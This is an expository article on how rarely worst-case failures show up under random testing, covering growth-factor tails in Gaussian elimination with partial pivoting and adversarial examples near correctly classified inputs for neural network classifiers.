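The 1990 paper by Trefethen and Schreiber also measured the growth factor $\rho$ of Gaussian matrices under partial pivoting. Growth much above $\sqrt{n}$ was so rare that sampling showed only the beginning of the tail, and numerical analysts guessed the rest from the shape of that part. Two theorems from 2026 confirm that large growth is extremely rare, but show that its probability falls differently than several of the field's leading researchers had believed.

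### What a million matrices showed

Trefethen and David Bau plotted the distribution of growth factors for Gaussian matrices with $n = 8$, 16 and 32 in their 1997 textbook *Numerical Linear Algebra*. Driscoll and Maki report that only two matrices in a million had a growth factor as large as $n$, and the largest growth factor was 11.99. The worst case is 128 for $n = 8$ and about 2 billion for $n = 32$, so nearly the whole range of possible values contained no samples. The rate of two in a million is also uncertain, with a relative error of about 70%, because it is based on only two events.

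Trefethen and Bau wrote that the density "appears to decrease exponentially" with the growth factor. Trefethen and Schreiber had been more confident, writing that experiments left "little doubt" about an exponential tail. In its simplest form, such a tail means that the probability of growth above $g$ falls like $e^{-cg}$ for some constant $c$. In 2006, Arvind Sankar, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng conjectured a looser version for any matrix with random noise added, in which a power of $g$ could replace $g$ in the exponent.

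Trefethen also made a conjecture about how the probability changes with the size of the matrix. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $M$, it states that

$$P\big(\rho > n^{1/2+\varepsilon}\big) < n^{-M}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Growth even slightly above $\sqrt{n}$, in the sense of a slightly larger power of $n$, would then become rarer than one in $n$, one in $n^{10}$ or one in $n^{100}$. Trefethen later offered $1,000 for a proof in *The Smart Money’s on Numerical Analysts* (SIAM News, 2012), while admitting that a solution "would have little practical effect".

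These two conjectures are easy to confuse, partly because Trefethen calls an event "exponentially unlikely" if its probability falls below every inverse power of $n$. That definition includes events with probability $n^{-\log n}$, which shrinks far more slowly than $e^{-n}$.

### A random walk into the tail

Driscoll and Maki used *multicanonical Monte Carlo*, a method from statistical physics, to measure the tail at probabilities too small for random sampling to reach. The method is a form of importance sampling in which the computer estimates the weights as it runs.

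They first divided the range of possible growth factors into $B$ bins. Let $P_b$ be the probability that a Gaussian matrix falls into bin $b$. Random sampling visits each bin in proportion to $P_b$, so it hardly ever visits the tail. The ideal sampler would visit all the bins equally often, which requires multiplying the probability of the matrices in bin $b$ by $1/(B P_b)$. With $M$ independent draws, the relative error would then be $\sqrt{(B-1)/M}$ in every bin, however small $P_b$ is.

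These factors depend on the probabilities the experimenter wants to find, so Driscoll and Maki started with the same guess $p_b$ for every bin and improved it in rounds. Each round has three parts.

1. **Walk.** The computer takes a matrix $x$ and adds a small random number to every entry to get a proposed matrix $y$. It moves to $y$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)}\cdot\frac{p_{b(x)}}{p_{b(y)}}\right\},$$

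where $\pi$ is the Gaussian density and $b(x)$ is the bin that contains $x$. Otherwise it stays at $x$. If the current guess is $10^{-6}$ for the bin of $x$ and $10^{-8}$ for the bin of $y$, the second fraction is 100, which pulls the walk towards the rarer bin.

2. **Count.** After a period that lets the walk forget its starting point, the computer records how often it visits each bin.

3. **Correct.** If the guesses were right, the walk would visit all bins about equally often. Suppose two neighbouring bins have guesses of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$, but the walk visits the second twice as often as the first. The data then suggest that the second bin is a fifth as likely as the first, not a tenth. The computer moves the guess in that direction, more cautiously when it has few visits to go on, and leaves the ratio alone if the walk missed either bin.

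The first round samples from the Gaussian distribution in the ordinary way, except that successive matrices are related. Later rounds push further into the tail because the computer keeps lowering the guesses for bins that the walk rarely visits. Multiplying the number of visits to each bin by the guess for that bin corrects for this bias.

Driscoll and Maki first tried the method on a problem with a known answer, the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. There are more than $10^{30}$ possible sequences. The computer generated 2 million of them over 20 rounds, and its estimates closely matched the exact distribution all the way to 0 and 100 heads, each of which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

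Matrices were harder because, deep in the tail, a large random change almost always leads back to a matrix with ordinary growth, which the walk then rejects. In one run with $n = 8$, the typical size of a change had to fall from 1/8 to about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. That run progressed well for around ten rounds, then stalled for another twenty before it got any further. The method also relies on what Driscoll and Maki call a bet that extremely rare cases lie close to merely rare ones. It could miss an isolated region of large growth, just as multilevel splitting can miss a bug that gives no warning.

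### Measurements and a fitted curve

Driscoll and Maki made twelve runs each for $n = 8$, 16 and 32, with different rules for restarting the walk. Each run had 70 rounds of a million matrices, for a total of 840 million matrices per size. The same number of independent draws would be expected to include events with probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$, while the biased walks produced estimates of about $10^{-60}$ and lower.

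For $n = 8$, the estimated probability of a growth factor of 40 was about $10^{-20}$. Driscoll and Maki compare this to an event that happens once in the age of the universe, which is about $10^{17}$ seconds. But someone who had tested one random matrix every second for that long would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing such growth. With a growth factor of 40, a solver would lose less than two of its 16 digits.

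One walk ended at an $8 \times 8$ matrix with a growth factor of almost 100. Ignoring signs, the last column of its triangular factor was approximately

$$1,\quad 1.99,\quad 3.97,\quad 6.99,\quad 14.1,\quad 25.6,\quad 50.0,\quad 99.7.$$

This is nearly the repeated doubling of Wilkinson's matrix. The walk found this pattern using only the growth factor, with no information about that matrix, but no run reached the bin that contained the maximum of 128.

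The estimates are less trustworthy further into the tail. The runs reached very different depths, but they agreed well over most of the range they covered, and very closely down to a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Driscoll and Maki accept that results of this kind are usually "not rigorous", because there is no general way to be certain that a walk has run long enough.

They fitted a curve to the tail of the more reliable data, above $10^{-12}$:

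$$f(g) = a_1 \exp\big(-a_2\, g^{a_3}\big).$$

The fitted power $a_3$ was 0.49 for $n = 8$, 0.42 for $n = 16$ and 0.41 for $n = 32$. A purely exponential tail would have $a_3 = 1$. The fitted curve is a *stretched exponential*, which falls considerably more slowly, although Spielman and Yu call it an exponential function. With $a_3 = 0.41$, doubling the growth multiplies the exponent by only 1.33. The best measurements were therefore already inconsistent with the simplest form of the conjecture, although they fit the looser version of Sankar, Spielman and Teng.

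### Proofs that large growth is rare

It was difficult to prove anything about partial pivoting because each row swap depends on the numbers in the matrix. After a few steps, the remaining rows are no longer independent Gaussian rows, because the solver has selected other rows as pivots. Elimination without pivoting does not have this problem, and mathematicians had good bounds for it much earlier.

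Sankar proved the first significant bound for partial pivoting in a 2004 doctoral thesis. With high probability, the growth factor of a Gaussian matrix is at most $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $O(\log n)$ stands for some constant times $\log n$. This bound is far smaller than $2^{n-1}$ for large matrices, but it does not explain why solvers succeed in practice. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would be about $5 \times 10^{20}$ at $n = 1{,}000$, more than double-precision arithmetic can tolerate.

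Huang and Tikhomirov (2024), in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, brought this down to a fixed power of $n$. For any $p \ge 1$ and large enough $n$, they showed that

$$P(\rho \ge n^t) \le 40^p\, n^{-pt} \qquad \text{for } t \ge Cp^2,$$

provided that rounding does not change the solver's choice of pivots, which they showed to be likely at sufficiently high precision. The number of bits lost to rounding is then typically proportional to $\log n$, whereas Sankar's bound allowed $\log^2 n$. However, they did not calculate the constant $C$, and the experiments pointed to a power of 1/2.

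Urschel proved Trefethen's conjecture in October 2026. For every $\alpha > 0$ there is a constant $C_\alpha$ such that, for all sufficiently large $n$,

$$P\big(\rho > \sqrt{n}\, e^{C_\alpha \sqrt{\log n}}\big) < n^{-\alpha}.$$

The extra factor $e^{C_\alpha\sqrt{\log n}}$ eventually becomes smaller than $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so the theorem implies the conjecture.

Each number that appears during elimination is a weighted sum of entries from one column of the original matrix. The solver has not used this column before, so the sum is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector. Urschel therefore needed to show that this length is rarely much more than $\sqrt{n}$. The weights involve the inverse of a block of the matrix, which can be enormous in a few directions. Urschel sets aside roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the worst directions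 and shows that the inverse is not too large in the others. A few more elimination steps, their number proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$, then bring in new random columns, which smooth out the bad directions. With partial pivoting, each step at most doubles the entries, so these steps contribute at most a factor of the form $e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$.

The power of 1/2 is also the best possible. The product of the pivots equals the determinant of the matrix, apart from its sign, so the largest pivot in absolute value is at least the geometric mean of the pivots' absolute values, $|\det A|^{1/n}$. For a Gaussian matrix, that mean is typically a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, while the largest original entry grows only like $2\sqrt{\log n}$.

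When Urschel's proof appeared, Trefethen released a partial proof that had been largely finished since 2015. It covers only the last pivot, but it allows for "diabolical" pivoting, in which an adversary arranges the rows as badly as the rules permit.

### Proof that the tail is not exponential

In November 2026, Spielman and Yu approached the question from the other side and proved that large growth cannot be too rare. For Gaussian matrices with $n \ge 122$, they showed that

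$$P(\rho \ge g) \ge \exp\!\left(-710\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\log n\right)$$

for every $g$ from $100\sqrt{n}\log n$ up to a limit that grows exponentially with $n$. As far as they know, this is the first non-trivial lower bound of its kind. Under an exponential tail, the exponent would have to grow in proportion to $g$. Here it grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of $g$, which any positive power of $g$ eventually overtakes. The theorem therefore also disproves the looser conjecture, of which Spielman was one of the authors.

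The proof constructs a route to large growth that is unlikely, but not absurdly so. Suppose $d$ rows remain towards the end of elimination. Given everything the solver has computed so far, the remaining columns are random normal vectors with the same covariance matrix. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the columns' variance in the direction where they vary most. By this stage it is typically at least about $n$, which corresponds to entries of around $\sqrt{n}$.

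At the next step, this variance grows by a factor of at least 7/5 if three things happen together:

- The pivot falls in a row that contributes at least its fair share to the direction of greatest variance.
- The other entries in the column are nearly as large as the pivot, so the solver subtracts large multiples of the pivot's row.
- The signs are such that the subtraction adds to the existing spread instead of cancelling it.

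Something similar happens at every step for Wilkinson's matrix. For a random column, the chance is roughly $n^{-cd}$ for some constant $c$. To bound it, Spielman and Yu compared the actual column, which varies much more in some directions than in others, with one that varies equally in all directions. GPT-5.4 proved a weak form of the lemma for this comparison, which Spielman and Yu then simplified and strengthened.

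Because the gains compound, reaching growth $g$ takes only about $\log(g/\sqrt{n})$ lucky steps, up to a constant. If they all happen at the very end, $d$ is never much larger than this number. The total probability is then about $n^{-cd^2}$, with a different constant. Substituting $\log(g/\sqrt{n})$ for $d$ gives the formula in the theorem. Making the growth ten times larger therefore requires a fixed number of additional lucky steps, each somewhat less likely than the last. Under an exponential tail, the same increase would make the exponent ten times larger.

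This result is compatible with Urschel's. Setting $g = n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ turns the lower bound into

$$\exp(-710\,\varepsilon^2 \log^3 n) = n^{-710\,\varepsilon^2 \log^2 n}.$$

The power $710\,\varepsilon^2\log^2 n$ increases without limit as $n$ grows, so the bound eventually falls below $n^{-M}$ for any fixed $M$, as Trefethen's conjecture requires. But it remains far above the $e^{-cn^{1/2+\varepsilon}}$ that an exponential tail would give. Spielman and Yu conclude that a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth factor is normally distributed, describes the tail better than an exponential one.

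### How much the error matters

The table shows how far out the disagreement lies for $n = 1{,}000$. It compares the lower bound with a simple exponential tail, $e^{-g}$, and with the curve that Driscoll and Maki fitted at $n = 32$. They never proposed using that curve for larger matrices, so it only illustrates the effect of extending its shape.

| Growth $g$ | Lower bound of Spielman and Yu | Curve of Driscoll and Maki for $n = 32$ | Exponential tail $e^{-g}$ |
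|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | $\exp(-3.2 \times 10^5)$ | $\exp(-1.0 \times 10^3)$ | $\exp(-10^5)$ |
| $10^{10}$ | $\exp(-1.9 \times 10^6)$ | $\exp(-1.2 \times 10^5)$ | $\exp(-10^{10})$ |
| $10^{30}$ | $\exp(-2.1 \times 10^7)$ | $\exp(-2.1 \times 10^{13})$ | $\exp(-10^{30})$ |

At $g = 10^5$, the lower bound is smaller than both other values, so it contradicts neither. At $10^{10}$ it rules out the exponential tail, and at $10^{30}$ it also rules out the fitted curve. The exponential tail is then too small by a factor of about $e^{10^{30}}$.

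Yet a probability of $\exp(-2.1 \times 10^7)$ is about one in $10^{9{,}000{,}000}$. If this were the true probability, nobody would ever see such a matrix by drawing Gaussian matrices at random, so a user of the solver could treat it the same as $\exp(-10^{30})$. Spielman and Yu state that their results are not a reason to stop using partial pivoting, because the results do not show that large growth has a significant probability.

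The theorem applies only for $n \geq 122$, so it does not contradict Driscoll and Maki's measurements for matrices with 8, 16 or 32 rows. Ordinary sampling at $n = 1{,}000$ could not have exposed the mistake either, because the theorem's lower bound exceeds $e^{-g}$ only when the growth factor $g$ reaches about 450,000, where both probabilities are about $e^{-450{,}000}$.

The probabilities in the table are only lower bounds, and Spielman and Yu did not try to find the best constant in place of 710, so the true probabilities of large growth may be far higher. Urschel's theorem bounds them from above, but only once $n$ is large enough, and it gives no values for $C_\alpha$ or for how large $n$ must be. An engineer therefore cannot use it to calculate the chance of losing six digits on a Gaussian matrix with 1,000 rows.

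The evidence for that still comes from samples. Urschel drew 7,500 Gaussian matrices at each of five sizes from $n = 64$ to 16,384, and found that the tail of $\rho/\sqrt{n}$ falls quickly and the distribution seems to narrow as $n$ increases. If an event never occurs in 7,500 draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on its rate. Any smaller figure for matrices of these sizes again relies on extrapolation.

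## A classifier of two spheres: clean random tests, errors under search

Numerical analysts can check a solver's answer, but the correct label for a photograph depends on human judgement, and nobody can write down the distribution photographs come from. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both difficulties by giving neural networks an artificial problem. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, was first presented as *Adversarial Spheres*.

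Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier is easy to write by hand, since it only has to check whether the point's distance from the origin exceeds, say, 1.15.

### Twenty million tests without an error

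The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It trained for a million steps, each on 50 new random points, for a total of 50 million points. Gilmer and colleagues then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ overall, and below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ on the inner sphere alone.

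They also ran an adversarial search, which starts from a random point and repeatedly moves in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. After each step, the search rescales the point to its original length, so the point stays on its sphere and its correct label doesn't change. The search stops at the first error or after 1,000 steps.

On the inner sphere, the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from its random starting points. Two random points on that sphere are typically $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The nearest errors may be even closer, because the search does not always find them.

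The search visits only points that the random test could have drawn. This rules out, here, a common explanation for such errors at the time, that they lie outside the region the data come from.

Gilmer and colleagues also plotted the network's decisions on flat two-dimensional slices through the origin. Each slice cuts the spheres in two circles. On a random slice, the boundary between the two answers was almost exactly where it should be, midway between the circles. On a slice through two errors that the search had pushed as far as it could, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices are so rare that a test of 10 million random points on the outer sphere had not revealed any.

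With the same training procedure, the search found no errors in any of the dimensions tested below 100, although that does not prove there were none. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7. If the failure rate had stayed the same and only the geometry had changed, the distance in 500 dimensions would have been about 0.3. It was actually 0.18, which suggests that the network had also learned the problem less well.

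Fifty million training points are very few for a space this large. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the spheres as under-sampled, and a quick calculation supports this. With 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new point on that sphere is typically about 1.2 away. Comparing new points with stored examples can even give the wrong answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own. The typical distances are 1.64 to the inner sphere's points and 1.84 to the outer sphere's.

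### Why errors at a fixed rate must be close

A *cap* is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as the region north of a line of latitude. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap grows least when the set is expanded to include every point within a distance $r$ of it. This is Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, which Klartag (2025) presents in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*. If a failure region covers 1% of the sphere, the points within $r$ of it therefore cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within $r$ of a 1% cap.

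A cap centered on the north pole contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds some height. On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.045 for $d = 500$. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104. Most points are within a few hundredths of the equator, so they are only about 0.1 from the cap.

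For a failure region with failure rate $p$, the mean distance from a random point is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. Gilmer and colleagues prove a bound of this form that holds for any classifier. If $p$ is fixed, the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

A second argument shows that this holds for nearly every point, as well as on average. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) proves that if a set covers at least half the sphere, all but a share of at most $\tfrac12 e^{-dr^2/2}$ of the sphere lies within a distance $r$ of it.

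Let $F$ be the set of points at least $r$ away from every error, and suppose $F$ covers half the sphere or more. Almost every point is then within $r$ of $F$. The errors are not, so they can make up at most the share left over, and $p \le \tfrac12 e^{-dr^2/2}$. Choosing

$$r > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/2p)}{d}}$$

contradicts this, so for such an $r$, more than half of all points must be within $r$ of an error. These points now form a set that covers over half the sphere, and applying the theorem again shows that almost all the others are only slightly further away. With $d = 500$ and $p = 1\%$, each of the two steps needs a distance of about 0.125 to reach 99% of the sphere, so 99% of points are within 0.25 of an error.

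The bound weakens as the failure rate falls, but very slowly:

| Failure rate $p$ | Largest possible mean distance, $d = 500$ | Largest possible mean distance, $d = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| $10^{-50}$ | 0.63 | 0.067 |

Reducing the failure rate from 1% to $10^{-20}$ makes errors $10^{18}$ times rarer but allows them to be only about four times as far away. The distance grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/d}$, so the bound is weak only when $p$ is exponentially small in $d$, and it gives no limit on the distance when $p$ is zero.

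Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. When a million random points were enough to measure a network's failure rate, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that its failure rate allowed. To increase this distance from 0.10 to 0.23, a developer would have to reduce the failure rate from 1% to $10^{-7}$.

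The network that passed all 20 million tests fits this pattern less well. A cap at a mean distance of 0.18 covers about 3 in 100,000 points of the sphere, so 10 million random tests would have hit it about 270 times. The network's failure region on the inner sphere is almost certainly at least 90 times smaller than that cap, and its errors are closer than the theorem requires. The search found these errors, but the theorem could not have predicted them from the test results, because a test with no errors is compatible with a failure rate of zero.

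### A network whose errors follow a formula

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, this *quadratic network* places a point $z$ on the outer sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1,$$

and on the inner sphere otherwise. Training determines the coefficients $\alpha_i$.

The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.592, and 1. If some $\alpha_i$ is greater than 1, the network misclassifies the point on the inner sphere with $z_i = 1$ and zeros everywhere else. If some $\alpha_i$ is less than $1/1.3^2$, it misclassifies the point on the outer sphere with $z_i = 1.3$ and zeros everywhere else.

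Random points mostly test the average coefficient. On the inner sphere, the $z_i^2$ add up to 1 and each is about $1/500$ on average, so $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ is usually close to the mean of the $\alpha_i$. In that mean, coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small.

With 50 million training points, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. With only a million, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The main text reports 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated failure rate of about $10^{-20}$, but the caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives 394 and $10^{-11}$. Even at the higher rate, a test of 20 million points would have about a 0.02% chance of finding an error.

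Both estimates come from a normal approximation. For the inner sphere, it gives

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (1-\alpha_i)}{\sqrt{2\sum_i (1-\alpha_i)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

This approximation can be far off in the tail, as an example with an exact answer shows. Suppose 250 of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong but their average is 0.8. Let $B$ be the share of a point's squared length that comes from the second group of coordinates. On the inner sphere, the sum is $0.5 + 0.6B$, so the network fails only if $B$ exceeds $5/6$. For a random point, $B$ follows a beta distribution with mean $1/2$ and standard deviation 0.03, which gives an exact failure rate of about $5 \times 10^{-34}$. The normal approximation gives $9 \times 10^{-19}$, which is too high by a factor of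 more than $10^{15}$. The published rates of $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-20}$ are therefore best taken to mean that failures are far too rare to find by random sampling.

A tester who drew a billion points per second for the age of the universe would have less than a one in a million chance of finding an error in this example. Yet nearly every point on the inner sphere is close to an error. Multiplying the first 250 coordinates of a typical point by about 0.58 and the others by about 1.29 raises $B$ from $1/2$ to $5/6$ and keeps the length at 1. This moves the point about 0.36, roughly a quarter of the distance between two random points.

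As with the system that fails when the mean of its inputs exceeds 0.1, random sampling can almost always miss a failure region that is close to nearly every input. Concentration of measure contributes to both effects. It keeps $B$ close to $1/2$ on almost every draw, so random tests rarely find the errors. It also leaves very few points on the sphere far from any given region of moderate size, so the errors are close enough for a search to find.

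However, the search needs a useful direction, which the gradient of the loss provides. A random step of length 0.36 is spread over 500 dimensions, so it typically moves a point only about 0.016 in the direction that matters.

A search may fail to find an error even when one is nearby. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Their search works because the loss rises as the point approaches an error. Regehr's bug, which is triggered when two 64-bit numbers are equal, has no similar signal to guide a search.

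Training does not necessarily remove rare errors either. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and trained it. Its average loss on test points fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps it had errors. Training minimises the average loss, which hardly changes when the network gets worse on points that are almost never sampled.

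A network can leave much of its input unused and still pass random tests. In 2,000 dimensions, the normal approximation gives a failure rate of $10^{-14}$ for a classifier that does not use 62% of the coordinates. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on the 2,000-dimensional problem, which needs at least 2,000 units for a perfect solution. They estimated its failure rates at $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one. There must be errors on the outer sphere, because some of its points lie entirely in directions that have no effect on the network's output.

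### Other concentrated distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument that almost every point is close to an error from the sphere to any input distribution and measure of distance for which concentration holds. The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of inputs that can lie more than $b$ away from a set with probability at least $1/2$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the coefficients above.) If the failure rate exceeds $\alpha(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs are within $b_1$ of a failure, and all but a share of at most $\alpha(b_2)$ are within $b_1 + b_2$ of one.

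In many spaces, $\alpha(b)$ is at most $k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 d}$ for some constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, once distances are scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart. The examples Mahloujifar and colleagues list include spheres, cubes, balls, random rotations and random permutations. In all these spaces, if the failure rate is a constant such as 1%, almost every input is within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a failure.

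The result also covers any input made of independent parts, numeric or not, when distance is the number of parts that differ. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent parts and the system fails on 1% of inputs. The bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that for at least 99% of inputs, changing about 300 parts or fewer can cause a failure. With a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the number rises only to about 500.

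The $1/\sqrt{d}$ scaling depends on the failure rate staying constant as $d$ grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the distance still shrinks towards zero if the failure rate falls more slowly than exponentially in $d$. If the rate falls exponentially, the distance may not shrink at all. A developer who has seen no failures in testing does not know which case applies.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) needs no initial failure rate because it applies the isoperimetric inequality to the classifier's answers instead of its errors. If a classifier gives some label to less than half of a sphere, other labels cover more than half, so almost every point with that label is close to a point with a different one. This holds even for a perfect classifier. But a nearby change of answer is a failure only if the correct label stays the same, and a perfect classifier changes its answer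 exactly where the correct label changes.

In the two-spheres problem, each sphere has a single correct label, so a classifier that checks an input's length makes no errors on either sphere. Concentration limits how far away errors can be if they exist, but it does not make them inevitable. The limit also holds only for inputs that are spread out widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that real image classes are more tightly localised than concentration theorems typically assume.

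## Images with random noise: what the error rate says about the nearest error

A tester who adds random noise to a photograph knows the exact distribution of the noisy copies, so concentration theorems apply to them whatever the photograph shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to make the strongest case that random tests are informative about worst-case failures. They argue that if a classifier gets even 1% of noisy copies wrong, we should expect errors very close to the original image, and that no strange property of neural networks is needed to explain them.

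### From a failure rate to a distance

Let $x_0$ be a correctly classified image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, and the failure rate $p$ is the probability that the network misclassifies the noisy image. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise does not change the correct label.

Suppose first that the failure region is a *half-space*, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at a distance $r$ from $x_0$. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. This part is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in any dimension, so

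$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is below one half.

The failure region of a network need not be flat. But among all regions with the same failure rate, half-spaces grow least when expanded, just as caps do on a sphere. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For a noisy copy $X$ and any failure region $E$ with failure rate $p$, it gives

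$$P\big(\text{distance from } X \text{ to } E \le t\big) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

When $t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. For any classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is therefore at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and 99% are within 0.47. The noise has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, roughly 170 times the distance of 0.23. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

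If the failure rate is ten million times lower, at $10^{-9}$, the limit on the distance to the nearest error is only 2.6 times as large, at 0.60.

This slow growth also means that the tester doesn't need to estimate the failure rate accurately. A thousand noisy copies contain about ten errors if $p = 1\%$, and an estimate of $p$ that is off by a third changes the calculated distance by only about 6%.

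However, the theorem concerns the noisy copies, whereas an attacker usually starts from the original image, which lies at the centre of the noise, where practically no noisy copy lands. For example, a classifier that fails on everything more than 38.96 away from $x_0$ gets about 1% of noisy copies wrong. A typical copy is within 0.17 of an error, but the original is about 39 away from one. To draw conclusions about original images, Ford and colleagues had to show that the failure regions of real networks look more like half-spaces.

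### Measured distances

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used the gradient to search for the error nearest to the original. The half-space relation predicts a distance of $2.33\sigma$, and for most images the distance they found was close to this. They searched only up to a distance of 1 and may have missed the nearest error.

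The agreement can be rough for an individual image. With $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda as "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to such an error is 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would misclassify about 38% of the noisy copies, so either this second kind of error was very common in noise or its region was shaped very differently from a half-space.

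For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.04$, Ford and colleagues predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 and found one at 0.159. They report a failure rate of 0.21% in noise, which would give a prediction of 0.115. A prediction of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so either the 0.21% or the 0.081 is probably a misprint.

They also started searches from the noisy copies, where the theorem does apply. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the theoretical maximum. So a developer could not move the errors much further from the noisy copies without making them rarer in noise.

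*Adversarial training* trains a network on images that an attack has altered. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 62.8% to 81.8% for one type of noise and from 59.3% to 82.8% for another. But it lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 72.7% on images with simulated fog, and from 92.2% to 77.0% on images with altered contrast. The link between small attacks and random corruption seems to hold mainly for corruption that resembles independent noise.

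Noise tests would also have been better than weak adversarial searches at exposing several defences that didn't work. Developers had proposed compressing images, resizing them at random or removing noise before classification. These defences seemed to stop attacks because they made the gradient useless to the search, but the errors were still there. None of the defences that Ford and colleagues examined improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

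The relation fails for at least one network. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset resisted small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, so small changes have no effect but large noise flips many pixels at once.

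### Noise that is too small

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that random noise can fail to reveal nearby errors. They found a successful attack on each image, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that attack. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable test images for which at least one perturbation caused an error.

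| Radius relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet50 network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.36% | not measured |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.1% | not measured |
| 10 | 41% | 36% | 2.5% |

The attack succeeded on 90% of the CIFAR-10 images and 94% of the ImageNet images. Someone who tested only with random noise twice as long as the attack's perturbation would have judged nearly all of these images safe.

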